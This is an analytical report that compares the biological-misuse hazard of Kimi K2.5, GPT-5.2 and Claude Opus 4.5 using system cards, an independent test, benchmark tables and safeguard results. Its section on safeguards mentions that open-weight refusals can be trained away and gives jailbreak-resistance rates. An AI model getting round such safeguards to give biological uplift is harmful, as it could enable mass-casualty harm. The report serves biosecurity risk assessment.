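OpenAI treated GPT-5.2 as High in biology. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that the model remained "on the cusp" of being able to.

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 with ASL-3 protections. It compared the model's help with that of the tools available in 2023, whereas OpenAI's baseline is the tools of 2021. The first widely used chatbots appeared between those dates, so Anthropic's baseline is probably stronger and its threshold slightly harder to reach. This difference is too small to justify ranking the two models, which their developers protected mostly as a precaution.

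Anthropic also concluded that Opus 4.5 had not reached the next threshold, which it then called CBRN-4 and which concerned help to state weapons programmes. Its confidence is hard to gauge, because it judges current models to be "significantly far away" from the threshold in one part of the card but calls the conclusion "less clear" than it would like in another. It says this is partly because secrecy limits what it knows about such programmes. The more cautious passage is the better guide, since it discusses this model specifically and gives reasons.

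Kimi K2.5 has no label because Moonshot published no assessment that could have produced one. The empty cell is not evidence of how dangerous the model is.

### The common test of April 2026

The independent researchers found that Kimi K2.5 had similar dual-use capability to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 and refused significantly fewer requests. This is the only evidence from a single evaluator testing all three models, so it carries more weight than anything in the two cards.

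"Similar" is still imprecise, because two quite different models can look similar under a 15-point margin. Dual-use capability can also include skills outside biology. The table therefore has separate cells for the study's biological scores, sample sizes and settings. They are marked "not checked", and the verdict on capability can't be firm until someone fills them in.

Unless the researchers had versions of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 without safeguards, Kimi K2.5 may have matched their scores only because safeguards blocked some of their answers. Poor settings for Kimi K2.5 would have had the opposite effect, making it look less capable relative to the other two models than it is.

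The finding about refusals is less fragile. It concerns the products that people could actually use, and all three models faced the same requests.

SecureBio's dashboard is a second common source. Its cells for Kimi K2.5 and Opus 4.5 are also "not checked", and they are the easiest to fill.

### General capability as a cross-check

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, gives a rough idea of whether similar biological scores would be surprising. Wizwand's *Reasoning & General on HLE Full*, a leaderboard page, lists all three models under two protocols, one of which apparently allows tools:

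| Model | With tools | Without tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.2% | 30.1% | 20.1 points |
| GPT-5.2, highest effort | 45.5% | 34.5% | 11.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43.2% | 30.8% | 12.4 points |

Kimi K2.5 scores highest of the three models with tools and lowest without them. Its lead over GPT-5.2 with tools and its deficit without them are both larger than chance would usually produce on this many questions. On the average of the two scores, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 are within a fifth of a point of each other, and Opus 4.5 is three points behind. These differences are small enough that all three models could plausibly have similar biological capability.

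Kimi K2.5 gains the most from tools, so if the April study tested biology without them, its results could understate Kimi K2.5's capabilities relative to the other two models.

However, exam scores may overstate what Kimi K2.5 can do in long practical tasks. CAISI found that its predecessor, Kimi K2 Thinking, was behind even the older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on agentic cyber and software work, and Kimi K3 later showed a similar weakness in building cyberattacks. Nobody has shown that the same is true of biology, but the results for these two other Moonshot models make it a reasonable concern for K2.5.

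### Safeguards and release

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 ran on their developers' or partners' servers, with safeguards that the companies could update. Kimi K2.5 refused less often than the other two models, and because it was an open-weight model, users could train away the refusals it had.

The American safeguards also varied. On a filtered set of known jailbreaks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Thinking avoided unsafe answers 97.5% of the time and the faster GPT-5.2 Instant 87.8%. Some of the failures were grader errors, and the rest seemed to reflect a real decline on illicit requests. The test covers many kinds of harm, so it is weak evidence about biology, but it shows that two models with the same product name can have different levels of protection. Neither card includes a jailbreak test that was also run on the other company's model.

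Open release does not guarantee wide use. According to CAISI, a month after its release Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek R1 at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. Download figures for Kimi K2.5 also remain unchecked. They would matter for assessing casual misuse, but less for assessing misuse by a determined group, which needs only one copy.

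| Step | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developer: not reported. Independent: April 2026 | Questions: numbers, and independent. Other kinds: not reported | Questions, agentic tasks, uplift trial: numbers. Red-teaming: without numbers | Kimi K2.5 can be judged only on outside evidence |
| Same test | No developer's score | Virology questions, format unclear. ProtocolQA, written | VCT, multiple-response. ProtocolQA, multiple-choice | No ranking from the cards |
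| Version and elicitation | April settings: not checked | Refused some questions | Best snapshot, some helpful-only | The cards favour Opus 4.5 by an unknown amount |
| Threshold | No label | Treated as High | ASL-3, next level ruled out with doubts | None |
| Common test | Similar to both rivals. Scores: not checked | Similar to Kimi K2.5. World-Class Biology 56.2% | Similar to Kimi K2.5. World-Class Biology: not checked | Supports rough equality, with limited confidence |
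| General capability, with and without tools | 50.2%, 30.1% | 45.5%, 34.5% | 43.2%, 30.8% | Rough equality is plausible |
| Safeguards and release | Open weights, fewest refusals. Rate and downloads: not checked | Closed, with safeguards for High | Closed, with ASL-3 protections | Kimi K2.5 was the most exposed |

### The verdict

A useful verdict states the models, the date and the kind of harm, and is specific enough for a later result to contradict. The verdict on these three models has two parts.

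*Capability.* In spring 2026, Kimi K2.5 was probably about as capable in biology as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. For each of those two models, there is about a 65% chance that Kimi K2.5 would have scored within ten points of it on a shared run of VCT in which refusals didn't affect the scores. This judgment would change if either American model, tested with its safeguards off, beat Kimi K2.5 by well over ten points on a common test.

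As released, Kimi K2.5 was the most hazardous of the three models (about 80% confidence). The finding most likely to reverse this judgment would be that, with safeguards removed from all three, Kimi K2.5 could not complete biological tasks that the other two could. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 can't be ranked against each other on hazard.

Both percentages are judgements based partly on arithmetic. If general capability predicts a biological score with a typical error of 5.8 to 8.8 points, two models of equal general capability will differ by less than ten points 58% to 78% of the time. The April finding raises that estimate, and the unchecked scores and settings lower it.

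Confidence is higher in the hazard claim because it would hold despite a larger error about capability. For low-skilled cyberattackers, Anterola and colleagues guessed exposure factors of 2.00 for open weights and 0.60 for a filtered service. With those factors, Kimi K2.5 would be less hazardous than a rival only if it added less than 30% as much harm at equal exposure. The factors may not apply to biology. If ordinary users could easily bypass the American models' filters, the gap in exposure would shrink and the three models might be equally hazardous.

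The verdict is also based on comparing the models with one another, without considering what else was available. The open-weight GLM-5.2, which CAISI rated about level with GPT-5.2 overall, has since become available. Withdrawing Kimi K2.5 now would therefore probably remove little risk, even if it were possible.

If Kimi K2.5 really was as capable as its rivals, its release also reduced what their filters could prevent. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* raises this problem about permissive open-weight models in general.

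### How a careless reader would go wrong

Ranking the three models by risk label reverses the hazard verdict. It puts GPT-5.2 ("High") and Claude Opus 4.5 ("ASL-3") at the top and Kimi K2.5, which has no label, at the bottom. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 have labels because their developers looked for dangerous capabilities, and the labels led to protections that Kimi K2.5 lacked.

Judging the models by page count would also wrongly make Opus 4.5 look the most dangerous. Anthropic's section on biological and similar weapons takes up about 14 pages, OpenAI's about three, and Moonshot published none. But OpenAI's document is an update that refers back to the GPT-5 card for its safeguards, and Anthropic spends many of its pages explaining methods and limits. It would be equally wrong to rank Opus 4.5 as the safest because its section is the longest.

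The ProtocolQA results are the easiest to misread, because Claude Opus 4.5 chose from a list of answers while GPT-5.2 had to write its own. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 90.7%, above the human baseline, and GPT-5.2 scored below 42%, which is worse than the median expert. Because the formats differed, these scores don't show that Claude Opus 4.5 is more than twice as good at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

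The four-point gap between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 on two SecureBio tests is similarly meaningless. GPT-5.2 scored 56.2% on World-Class Biology, and Opus 4.5 scored 52.4% on creative biology. Both tests require unusual biological knowledge, but neither report shows that the questions are the same. SecureBio also left out refused questions, while Anthropic reported the score of its best snapshot.

A comparison that relies only on a card's prose can also repeat its errors. Anthropic writes that Opus 4.5 exceeded Claude Sonnet 4.5 on both long virology tasks, but in the scores beside that sentence, Opus 4.5 is ahead on only one, with 91.2% against 88%. On the other, it scored 84.5% against Sonnet 4.5's 89%, which is a decline unless a figure is misprinted.

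The last of these errors comes from similar model names. Kimi K2 Thinking, K2.5, K2.6 and K3 are different models, but a search for one also returns results for the others. Putting Reflection AI's VCT score of 50.5% for Kimi K2.6 in the empty K2.5 cell, next to 47.7% for Opus 4.5, would be a mistake because the score is for a later model and comes from 107 text-only questions.
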